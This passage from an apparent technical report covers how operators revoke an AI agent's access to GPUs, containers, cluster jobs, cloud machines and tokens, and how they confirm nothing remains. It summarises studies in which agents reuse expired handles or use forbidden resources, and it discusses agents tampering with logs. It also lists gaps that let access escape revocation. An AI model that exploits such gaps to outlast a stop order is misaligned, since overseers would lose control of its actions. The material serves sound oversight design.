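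Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow local sockets, shared memory or network connections, and its file rules don't cover device files, so it would miss the GPU descriptor in path 2 and the container request in path 4. Its rule for exiting processes can also spread the mark too far. When an orphaned process exits, the mark may go to systemd, which has adopted the process. If systemd then passed the mark to every service it started, the descent query would return much of what runs on the server.

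In *Agent libOS* (2026), the agent works through a runtime that records explicit links from the model call to the tool, the system call and the resource, including any human decision on the way. The runtime also identifies missing evidence. This avoids guessing the links from times and file names, but the record covers only what passes through the runtime.

| System | Follows child processes? | Follows a file to a later reader? | Connects a local daemon's work to the right request? | Connects actions to the model's replies? |
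|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux audit | Yes, by login ID | No | No | No |
| CamFlow | Yes | Yes | Only together with many false links | No |
| AgentSight | Yes | Not by a stated rule | No | Yes |
| Agent-Warden | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these systems covers all eight paths. An operator could cover most of the example without AgentSight's second model by combining a kernel record with request IDs from the harness, the container daemon and the scheduler.

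### Where the record fails

A harness might pass the request ID to its programs in an environment variable, a named piece of text that child processes inherit. Any program can delete the variable, and some scripts have ordinary reasons to start other programs without it. The kernel's login IDs and control groups don't depend on programs passing them on. An agent with administrator rights may still be able to change them or turn off the recording, so the operator should send the records to another machine as they arrive.

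Copied tokens cause a different problem, because when the script in path 7 reads a file that contains the token, the kernel handles it as an ordinary read. A descent query that follows only processes, handles and jobs misses the script, while following every read and write brings back dependence explosion. Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where information went, but a bearer token belongs in both. The operator can narrow the search by following reads and writes only from files and messages known to have contained a token.

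Gaps in the record are dangerous because they look like periods when nothing happened. Linux audit can lose events when its queue is full, although it counts the losses. Agent-Warden loses its marks on files when the machine restarts, and sometimes when the kernel needs memory. LPM avoids gaps by refusing operations it can't record, but Bates and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who exhausts its resources could halt the whole machine. For a shared GPU server, it may be better to let work continue and treat what happened during the gap as unknown.

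A detailed record also collects secrets. AgentSight copies prompts and replies, command lines may include passwords, and CamFlow can store the contents of network packets. Anyone who obtained these records might be able to use the access tokens in them. The descent query needs only IDs, times and causes, so the operator can leave out most of this content or store it separately with stricter access controls.

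The operator has to keep each arrow in the provenance graph for as long as anything below it may still be running. A cloud machine could run for months after the shell command that created it. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* describes LogGC, which removes unreachable objects from old audit logs and can reduce their size by a factor of ten. A similar tool for stop orders would have to keep the entry for that shell command until the machine was gone.

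### What a program used and what it could use

The descent query finds access that a program has received or used, but not access it could get later through its ambient authority. For example, no arrow would have led from the test server to GPU 3 before the server first opened the GPU.

Zhou and Zhang recommend that people who evaluate agents examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. An operator with a stop order needs both kinds of evidence too:

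| Question | Record of events | Copy of current permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs have opened GPU 3? | Yes | No |
| Which programs could open it next? | No | Yes |
| Which grant led to this process? | Yes | No |
| Which programs could ask the container daemon for a GPU? | No | Yes |

The operator can take each live process that the query returns and add an arrow to every device and service it may use, which gives an upper bound on their access. The operator should read group memberships from the running processes, not from the system's current list.

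Failed attempts to open a device are useful to record after the stop order. A program that keeps trying to open GPU 3 after the operator has removed its permission is probably a leftover that the query missed. LPM doesn't record such attempts, but Linux audit can if the operator's rules include failed calls.

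## Can access be built so that every delegation is listed and revocable?

A provenance record describes access that another part of the system granted, so access can exist without an entry. For example, Linux will deliver the GPU descriptor in path 2 whether or not the audit system records the transfer. The program that grants access can prevent this by also keeping the list and refusing any access that isn't on it.

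### An intermediary with an off switch

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, started from a system in which any program may copy its capabilities and pass them on, and wrote that there "privileges once granted can never be revoked". If program A gives B a capability and later trusts B less, A can send B a weaker one, but B can keep the old one and may already have given copies to others.

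One remedy was a caretaker, a program that uses its own capability on B's behalf until A tells it to stop. Redell objected that every access would then cost an extra call, and that B would have to use different commands from those for the object itself. He replaced the caretaker with a link segment, a tiny piece of memory that contains one capability. If the agent and helper in path 2 ran on such a system, the delegation would go like this:

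1. The agent creates a link segment.
2. It makes an indirect capability for the link. A holder can use whatever capability is stored there but can't take it out.
3. It copies its own GPU capability into the link.
4. It removes any rights from that copy that the helper doesn't need.
5. It gives the helper the indirect capability.

Each time the helper uses the GPU, the system follows the link from the indirect capability to the real one. The agent can revoke access without a list of holders by destroying the link, which disables every copy of the indirect capability, including copies the agent doesn't know about.

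The helper can put its own link in front of the agent's before sharing the GPU with a logging program. The logging program then has only the rights that both links allow, and either the agent or the helper can cut off its access. For a stop order, the operator should create the outermost link and keep control of it, because a stopped agent can't switch off any links.

Following links took time on every access, and a program could join them in a loop that the system would follow forever. Redell therefore proposed building revocation into the system as a family tree of capabilities. A program could make either an equal copy of a capability or a child, and removing rights from a capability would also remove them from its equal copies and all their descendants. The program would have to choose between the two when it passed the capability on, before it knew whether it would want it back. Redell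 recommended making a child, which could be revoked, whenever there was any doubt.

He also described access that ends automatically. A program that calls another could mark a capability to be revoked when the call returns. This would suit a helper that takes one measurement, but not one that monitors a training run all afternoon.

### How seL4 keeps the tree

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs. Grosvenor and Walker (2026), in *seL4 Reference Manual*, explain that the kernel stores all capabilities in its own tables, and a program refers to one by its position. Every copy therefore goes through the kernel, which records where it came from in a capability derivation tree.

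Suppose a driver service on seL4 operates the GPU, and other programs send it requests through an endpoint, a kernel object for passing messages. A manager program that the operator controls sets up access for two teams:

1. The manager creates the endpoint and receives the original capability to it.
2. From the original, it makes a capability with badge 17, a number that identifies the grant to the driver service. It keeps this capability and gives the agent a copy.
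3. The agent gives the helper a copy of its copy.
4. The manager makes another capability with badge 18 and gives a copy to Team 2's program.

The kernel's tree now looks like this:

```
original (manager)
├── badge 17 (manager)
│   ├── copy (agent)
│   └── copy (helper)
└── badge 18 (manager)
    └── copy (Team 2's program)
```

The helper's copy is beside the agent's, not below it, because seL4 allows only one level of copies under a badged capability. This affects who can take it back:

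| Capability on which a program calls revoke | What the kernel deletes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Everything below it | The original |
| Badge 17 | The agent's and helper's copies | Badge 17 itself and all of Team 2's access |
| The agent's copy | Nothing | The whole tree |

The manager can end the agent's access and any access passed on from it, but the agent can't take back what it gave the helper. Kaspersky's *ocap family revoke policy* describes a similar tree in which revoking a capability also removes it from the named holder.

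When seL4's revoke operation finishes, no capability derived from the chosen one remains in any program's tables. According to Grosvenor and Walker, the operation may stop partway if it destroys the thread running it or deletes the table that contains the chosen capability. The operator can avoid both by running revoke from a manager that doesn't depend on anything below badge 17.

The tree contains every derived capability, but none of the ordinary capability-management calls in the manual lists them. An operator who wants to know who had access as well as revoke it needs the manager to keep its own record. The badge helps only partly, because the agent and helper have the same one.

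CheriBSD's *CHERI_REVOKE(2)* describes a different method for processors that support capabilities in hardware. A program marks regions of its memory, and the kernel revokes the capabilities that refer to them. The kernel selects capabilities by the memory they refer to, not by who passed them on, so it couldn't revoke one team's access to a region and leave another team's in place.

### What the tree leaves out

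Revocation ends future use, but Redell noted that it can't undo anything a program has already done with a capability. If the helper has copied the model's weights into its own memory, it still has them. Memory that no program can reach may also keep its contents for a while, because seL4 may not erase a destroyed object's memory until it is about to reuse that memory.

Nor does deleting a capability clear the GPU's queue. The driver service has to cancel the agent's earlier commands and release its GPU memory.

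The tree also covers only one machine. It can't contain the cluster job, the cloud machine's credentials or the token in path 7, which is just text to the kernel. Most machine-learning software is written for Linux. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, but its tree would then show that the virtual machine has the GPU but not which processes inside it do.

### Why restricting a process doesn't recall what it passed on

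FreeBSD's Capsicum stays closer to ordinary Unix software by using file descriptors as capabilities. A process can enter "capability mode", after which it can't open files or devices by their global names. It can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives, and files inside directories for which it has a descriptor. Its children start in the same mode and can't leave it. A program can also restrict a descriptor, for example to reading only.

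Capability mode removes most of the ambient authority that complicated the earlier scans. A test server in this mode couldn't open GPU 3 by name, so an operator who found no GPU descriptor or mapping in it would have much less reason to worry that it could still reach the GPU.

Capsicum's restrictions apply to one process or one descriptor. If the agent has already sent the helper a GPU descriptor, reducing the rights on the agent's own copy doesn't change the helper's. Putting the helper into capability mode doesn't remove its access either, because it keeps the descriptors it already has. The forwarding descriptor that Oliveira asked about on the FreeBSD mailing list would make that access revocable, and it is essentially Redell's intermediary.

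### Revoking an agent's tools

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies revocation to a coding agent's tool calls. Its monitor, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools. For each task, somebody writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden and which events end a grant.

In his main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. At first it can edit only the first file and run that file's tests.

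1. **Request:** The model asks for access to the second file, and the monitor checks whether the contract allows this.
2. **Grant:** The monitor issues handles for the file. Each one is tied to the task, the file, the kind of access and a numbered period, which Santos-Grueiro calls an epoch.
3. **Invoke:** The model reads and edits the file by presenting the handles.
4. **Close:** When the tests pass, the monitor ends the period. It removes the handles from the model's list of tools and refuses any later call that uses them.

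The model may still have the file's name, but the name alone doesn't give access. Only trusted events, such as a test result from a process that the monitor started, can close or renew a grant. The model can't do either by writing that it has finished a subgoal.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with the same system without its closing step, which revokes access. Both versions gave the agent the same starting access and the same grants at the same turns, and both completed all 10 runs. PORTICO then rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the expired access, while the other version permitted them. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B was told to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter a code repository or contact another computer. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version allowed them.

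A system that never revokes access will accept old handles, so these results show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often agents reuse old access. In 14 tasks on real Python projects, the agent did nothing forbidden even with full access.

Refusing expired handles may matter more than hiding them from the model. In four test scenarios, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden requests, while a version that showed the model a broader menu under the same rules blocked 84. Neither let a forbidden request through. In a separate set of tasks, PORTICO blocked 48 requests and the broader-menu version blocked 39.

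Tight control also stopped some legitimate work. In one set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a simpler sandbox. In a comparison based on real projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with revocation and in all 42 without it. Some contracts closed access too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write, which could be a bigger problem for a team whose tasks change every day.

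### What a shell does to the guarantee

PORTICO's guarantee assumes that every tool call goes through the monitor and that the monitor's catalogue correctly identifies what each call will use and change. A tool that reads one named file meets both conditions easily, but a shell tool makes them harder to meet, because a command such as `python train.py` doesn't show which devices the script will open.

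Santos-Grueiro's monitor classifies shell commands where it can and denies the rest or asks for approval. He tested this only on the commands in his experiments, and he excludes unmonitored routes from his claims, which is a large exclusion for agents that work mainly through the shell.

In Path 1, suppose the monitor grants GPU access and the agent uses it to start the detached training run. Closing the grant prevents the agent from starting another run that way, but the existing run keeps its descriptor. To end that run too, the team would need a tool that starts training runs, records which grant each one used and kills a grant's runs when that grant closes.

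### Cutting off everything at once

A team can instead put the agent and everything it starts inside one boundary, such as a virtual machine, a dedicated cloud account or a reserved group of machines. To carry out a stop order, the operator shuts down the whole boundary. Destroying a virtual machine, for example, ends all its processes together, so the operator doesn't need to classify shell commands or find descriptors in unread messages.

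| | Revoking single grants | Cutting a whole boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can end one agent's access to a shared device | Ends everything inside, including work the team wants |
| Speed | Quick for new requests, but accepted work needs separate cancellation | One action for a virtual machine; a cloud account still has to be emptied |
| Shared work | Continues if each team has its own grant | Stops if it is inside |
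| Existing software | Has to use a new kernel, new tools or new handles | Mostly runs unchanged |
| What can escape | Access by a route that the mechanism doesn't control | Anything that the agent set up outside |

Santos-Grueiro's tests give only indirect evidence for this comparison. In scenarios that tempted the agent with forbidden resources, it used one in 86% of runs in the simple sandbox and in none under PORTICO. So a coarse boundary like the sandbox does little to control what happens inside it. He didn't test what remains after an operator cuts off a sandbox.

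For a stop order, the lack of control inside the boundary matters less, because the operator wants to end everything there anyway. The main difficulty is shared work. If path 3's inference server ran inside the agent's virtual machine, every stop would interrupt the server's users. If it stays outside, the agent can't share GPU memory with it without an exception to the boundary. The team could copy the finished model to the server, which uses more memory but leaves nothing shared. A virtual machine with its own GPU also leaves that GPU idle whenever the agent isn't using it.

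The two approaches work well together if the team uses the boundary for local programs and revocable grants for requests that leave it. In the worked example, the training run, the helper, the evaluation container and the container daemon could run in one virtual machine, and destroying it would close paths 1, 2 and 4. The machine's only network connection would lead to a gateway, a service that keeps the real credentials and makes outside requests for the agent. The gateway would list every cluster job, cloud rental and task for the peer agent, and cancel them when the operator revokes the agent's grant. The script in path 7 could also fetch results through the gateway, so the agent would never have a token to copy.

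Such a gateway has to parse each request in enough detail to identify what to cancel. That is easier for "submit this job" than for an arbitrary shell command, although the job can still delegate further once it runs. The team could run the agent's jobs on a separate group of cluster machines, with the same gateway as their only outside connection. The peer agent would remain outside both boundaries, and the gateway could only send the peer agent's operator a request to stop the benchmark.

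## How can an operator show that no access is left?

After closing the eight paths, the operator has separate evidence for each one, such as an empty control group on the GPU server, an empty queue on the cluster or a terminated machine at the cloud provider. All of this evidence can be accurate while the agent still has access, because a request may be travelling between two systems that both look empty.

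Suppose the operator checks the cluster before the cloud machine:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:10:00 | The cluster's controller shows no jobs from the agent |
| 16:10:01 | A program on the cloud machine sends the controller a job request |
| 16:10:02 | The operator terminates the cloud machine, and the provider confirms it |
| 16:10:03 | The request arrives and the job starts |

Neither report was wrong. If the operator had blocked submissions before checking the queue, the controller would have refused the late request.

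### Messages in transit

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates this problem with two processes, *p* and *q*, that pass a single item back and forth. An observer records the connection from *p* to *q* as empty while *p* has the item. Then *p* sends the item, and the observer records *p* and *q* while it is in transit. The record shows no item, although the system always contains exactly one. If the observer instead records *p* while it still has the item and the connection after *p* sends it, the record shows two items.

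The record is consistent only if its parts reflect the same messages sent by *p*. The number of messages *p* sent before the observer recorded *p* must therefore equal the number it sent before the observer recorded the connection. A similar condition applies to the messages *q* has received.

Chandy and Lamport's method uses a special message called a marker:

1. A process records its own state, then sends a marker on each outgoing connection before sending anything else there.
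2. When a process receives its first marker, it records its own state, notes that connection as empty and sends markers on its own outgoing connections.
3. On each of its other incoming connections, it records the messages that arrive after it recorded its own state and before the marker.

The result includes messages in transit. The method assumes that connections deliver every message in order and that every process follows the rules. An operator can't make a cloud provider or another company's agent send markers.

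*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) uses counts instead. In a diffusing computation, one machine starts the work and others can pass parts of it on. A machine must return one signal for every message it receives. It may send the last signal it owes only after it has received signals for all the messages it sent.

| Event | Signals the operator's program awaits | Signals the agent owes | Signals the agent awaits | Signals the scheduler owes |
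|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's program gives the agent a task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent submits a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent finishes its own work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The job ends and the scheduler sends its signal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent sends its signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the starting machine's count returns to zero only after all the work has ended, and that it always does so eventually once the work ends. The starting machine doesn't need a list of the others, and that would be very useful for a stop order. But if the operator kills the agent after the second row, the agent never sends its signal and the operator's count stays at one. The count then won't falsely show that the work has ended, but it also can't show when the work does end unless another program takes over the agent's part.

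### Why access can outlast the work

Both methods can detect that a computation has ended, but Zhu and Wang point out that this differs from authority ending. All processes may be idle while a valid credential or a scheduled task can still lead to new work. Conversely, the peer agent in path 8 may work all night under Team 2's grant after Team 1's grant has lost all effect.

The operator needs to know whether anything can still use a device under the withdrawn grant. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to check this across several services.

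### From a withdrawn grant to a verdict

In the protocol, each grant has a numbered period called an epoch. Suppose Team 1's approval of the agent is in epoch 4 when the stop order arrives:

1. A central ledger records that epoch 4 has ended. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that programs have already sent between services under epoch 4.
2. The issuer of grants refuses to create, extend or pass on any access under epoch 4.
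3. Each service that controls a resource installs a fence, which refuses every later request that relies on epoch 4.
4. Each service lists the jobs, timers, credentials, reservations and other items that depend on epoch 4. It ends each one or shows that it can have no further effect.
5. The software that collects the evidence matches every message on the fixed list to one outcome. A service accepted it and listed the resulting work, a fence refused it, or it expired.
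6. Work that has enough support from another current grant may move to that grant.

Each service then signs a report, and a verifier checks the reports together.

Steps 1 and 2 don't stop a job that is already scheduled. The job can still reach a GPU until the GPU's service installs its fence. If the service accepts a request before then, it must later issue a receipt that names the request and the grant and shows that it accepted the request before installing the fence. The service determines this order from its own log, so no one has to compare clocks between services.

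In step 5, the software compares message IDs rather than totals, because the totals would still agree if one message were missing and another appeared twice.

For step 6, the operator can use VERA, the rule from Liu and colleagues, to find the agents that another team still supports. The work then has to switch grants in one indivisible operation that includes a new permission check, and the scope of the remaining task can't widen.

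The verifier reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Every service on the list has a working fence and a complete report, and every message has an outcome | All eight paths are closed, with evidence for each |
| Not finished | The evidence shows something that can still act under the old grant | Job 4817 is still in the queue |
| Cannot be determined | Nobody has found a leftover, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | The peer agent's operator hasn't replied |

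If any access is known to remain, the verdict is "not finished", even when other evidence is missing. For example, this applies if job 4817 is in the queue and the peer agent's operator hasn't replied. The protocol never changes a verdict to "finished" just because a time limit has passed.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, and all 17 gave the expected result. In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

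| What the controlling software did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the grant but installed no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the grant and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Did the same, then restarted from its saved records | 0 of 1 |
| Did the same while another process still held an outdated copy of the records | 0 of 1 |

The fence explains why the later attempts failed, because the worker had scheduled the action before the controlling software did anything different. In other cases, a fence was missing or a service supplied no evidence, and the software correctly returned "cannot be determined".

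A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the grant was retired. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that the checker couldn't detect the changes just by comparing fingerprints. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

All of this ran locally, without a cloud provider, cluster scheduler or GPU. The "services" were labels in a test program, and the protected actions were entries in a file. The results are a useful check on the design because they show that the software follows its own rules in these cases, but they leave open whether a real service could supply the evidence the protocol needs.

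### Where a fence has to be

Building a fence for a real service can be difficult because work may continue after the permission check. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this in existing software. He paused authorised work, changed the permissions or other state, waited for a sign that everything had ended, and then let the work resume.

| System | Sign that access or work had ended | What happened next | After his repair |
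|---|---|---|---|
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Kafka confirmed that it had deleted the permission to write | A server that hadn't yet applied the deletion allowed a write in 10 of 10 trials | 0 of 10 |
| NATS, which passes messages between programs | The counters showed no stored or pending messages | A program that had already received a message published its result in 30 of 30 trials | 0 of 30 |
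| Kubernetes | A new request failed after the deletion of the permission | A request that had already passed the check created its object in 30 of 30 trials | 0 of 30 |

In each system, the authorised work that was supposed to finish still finished after the repair. Santos-Grueiro arranged the delays deliberately, so the results don't show how often such delays occur in normal use.

For Kafka, he first thought it would be enough to wait until every server had applied the deletion. That prevented new requests from passing the permission check, but one that had already passed it could still write. His formal model of the process had stopped at the check, before the write. His final fence therefore tracks requests that have passed the check, refuses new ones under the old permission, and confirms that access has ended only when the earlier ones have finished. With this fence, Kafka handled 15%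 to 19% fewer requests per second in the tests. The fence covers one type of write on a fixed set of servers.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes stopping future use from stopping all effects that existing permission can still cause. Removing the agent's permission to open GPU 3 achieves only the first, because open descriptors and mappings keep working. A complete fence would have to sit where commands enter the GPU's queue, and the driver would have to remove the mappings and cancel or finish the commands already queued.

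*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' work on cloud machines and other devices, gives a similar example. In three runs where the grants were revoked before submission, the system created no device commands. But a file read already in the queue finished under its earlier permission.

The repair also depends on the controls a service offers. When a program asks GitHub to merge a code change, it can require that the change still be the version somebody reviewed. The GitHub tool for AI agents that Santos-Grueiro tested didn't offer this condition, and in one run it merged a newer version. Extra checks before the merge can't solve this, because the code may change after the last check.

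Santos-Grueiro's method returns "cannot be determined" when evidence is missing. He tried it on eight operations and found too little evidence for seven of them. He chose these operations to test whether the method would avoid guessing, so seven in eight is not a general failure rate. The result does suggest that this verdict may be common until services document more of what happens after a permission check.

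### The list of services

The protocol's weakest assumption is that the list from step 1 is complete. If a listed service doesn't respond, the operator gets "cannot be determined". But the protocol doesn't check for a report from an unlisted service, so the operator may wrongly get "finished". In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents stored credentials on another company's storage service, which a list of OpenAI's own systems wouldn't have included. Santos-Grueiro's method likewise can't detect a route through a service that nobody put in the model.

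An operator can make the list more reliable by limiting the agent's network connections to the listed services before the agent starts. A connection to any other service then fails, and the operator can decide whether to add that service to the list. A listed service can still pass work on to others, so the operator also has to find out where each listed service sends requests.

Other assumptions could fail in the worked example too:

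| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every use of a resource goes through a fence | Linux doesn't check the grant when a program uses an open GPU descriptor |
| Every item records the grant it relies on | The test server can open GPU 3 because of its account, with no link to a grant |
| Every message between services has an ID and a recorded outcome | The scheduler discards the request ID |
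| Nobody can pass on old access without the issuer | The helper can send its descriptor to another program, and anyone can copy the token |
| The kernel and the services' records are trustworthy | An agent with administrator rights may have changed them |

A service with one of the first four failures can't give a complete report, so if the operator knows about the failure, the verdict should be "cannot be determined". False records are more dangerous because they can look complete.

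### Auditing the eight paths

Most teams don't have fences of this kind, so their operators have to combine the evidence that existing systems provide:

| Path | How to find it | What ends it | Evidence that it has ended | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training run | The agent's control group and a scan for GPU handles | Killing the control group | `populated` reads 0 and a new scan finds no leftover | Programs started through the service manager |
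| 2. Helper | A scan for GPU descriptors and mappings, with `kcmp` to match them | The helper closes both, or the operator restarts it and clears any stored descriptor | A new scan, including the service manager's store | A descriptor in an unread message |
| 3. Shared GPU memory | The agent's transcript and a list of programs that use the GPUs | Every program with a reference releases the memory | The inference server has restarted without the region, and memory use has fallen as expected | Other programs that imported the memory |
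| 4. Container | A label, or an ID in the transcript | Removing it through Docker | Docker no longer lists it, and none of its processes has a GPU open | Unlabelled containers that it requested |
| 5. Cluster job | The job ID and the submitting user | Blocking submissions, then cancelling the jobs | The controller shows no jobs for that user while the block is in place | Follow-up jobs, if agents share an account |
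| 6. Cloud machine | Activity logs, inventories and the bill, in every region | Blocking its role, disabling triggers and terminating it | Repeated searches find nothing after the logs have caught up | Resources that the logs and inventories omit |
| 7. Copied token | The transcript and the issuer's log | Revocation or expiry | Every service refuses the saved token after its cache has expired | Who had copies, and any exchanges the issuer didn't log |
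| 8. Peer agent | The task ID and messages to the peer | Its operator stops the work and refuses further requests under the old grant | A complete list from that operator, with proof that each item has ended | Everything, if that operator can't list or block the work |

The evidence in the fourth column is reliable only if the operator collects it in the right order. The operator should first block new requests wherever possible, then wait for messages already in transit, and then make the final checks.

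Suppose the operator has closed the first six paths by 16:20 and the token in path 7 is self-contained. The script can still use the token until it expires at 16:41, so the verdict is "not finished". At 16:41, the issuer's log shows that nobody exchanged the token for another. If the peer agent's operator still can't list the agent's pending tasks, the verdict changes to "cannot be determined", and waiting another day wouldn't settle it.

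The operator can still make a narrower statement, such as "no process on the GPU server can use a GPU under this grant". That may be enough to return the server to other teams. The statement should name the services it covers and list the peer agent's access as unknown.

### When to cut power or the network

When the verdict is "cannot be determined", Zhu and Wang say the operator should resolve the gap or isolate the system concerned. Cutting the network or power is a blunt form of isolation that makes sense when the possible harm in the next few minutes is worse than the lost work. It is easier to justify if the agent is deleting data or breaking into other systems, or has administrator rights and the operator can no longer trust the machine's records.

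| Action on the GPU server | What it stops | What continues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | New requests between the server and other machines | Local GPU work, and everything that other machines have already accepted | Everyone on the server loses their connection |
| Cut the power | All computation on the server | The cluster job, cloud machine, token and peer agent | Everyone's unsaved work, and the evidence in memory |

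If the operator can wait, it is better to cut the network first. The operator can then inspect the server's processes, descriptors and unread messages, provided the server is still reachable through a local console or a separate management network. Cutting the power erases that evidence. If a problem affects only one GPU, resetting that device would disturb fewer people.

Isolating the server works only while it stays disconnected. A program on the server may keep retrying a cloud request and succeed as soon as the connection returns, and a scheduled task may start after a reboot. Before reconnecting the server, the operator should revoke the agent's credentials at the outside services and disable the programs that start at boot.

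In the worked example, unplugging the GPU server would be a poor choice because the agent is doing ordinary work, other teams use the server, and four of the eight paths lead to hardware elsewhere. If the operator had to isolate something, the cloud machine would be a better candidate, because blocking its network traffic wouldn't affect the other teams.
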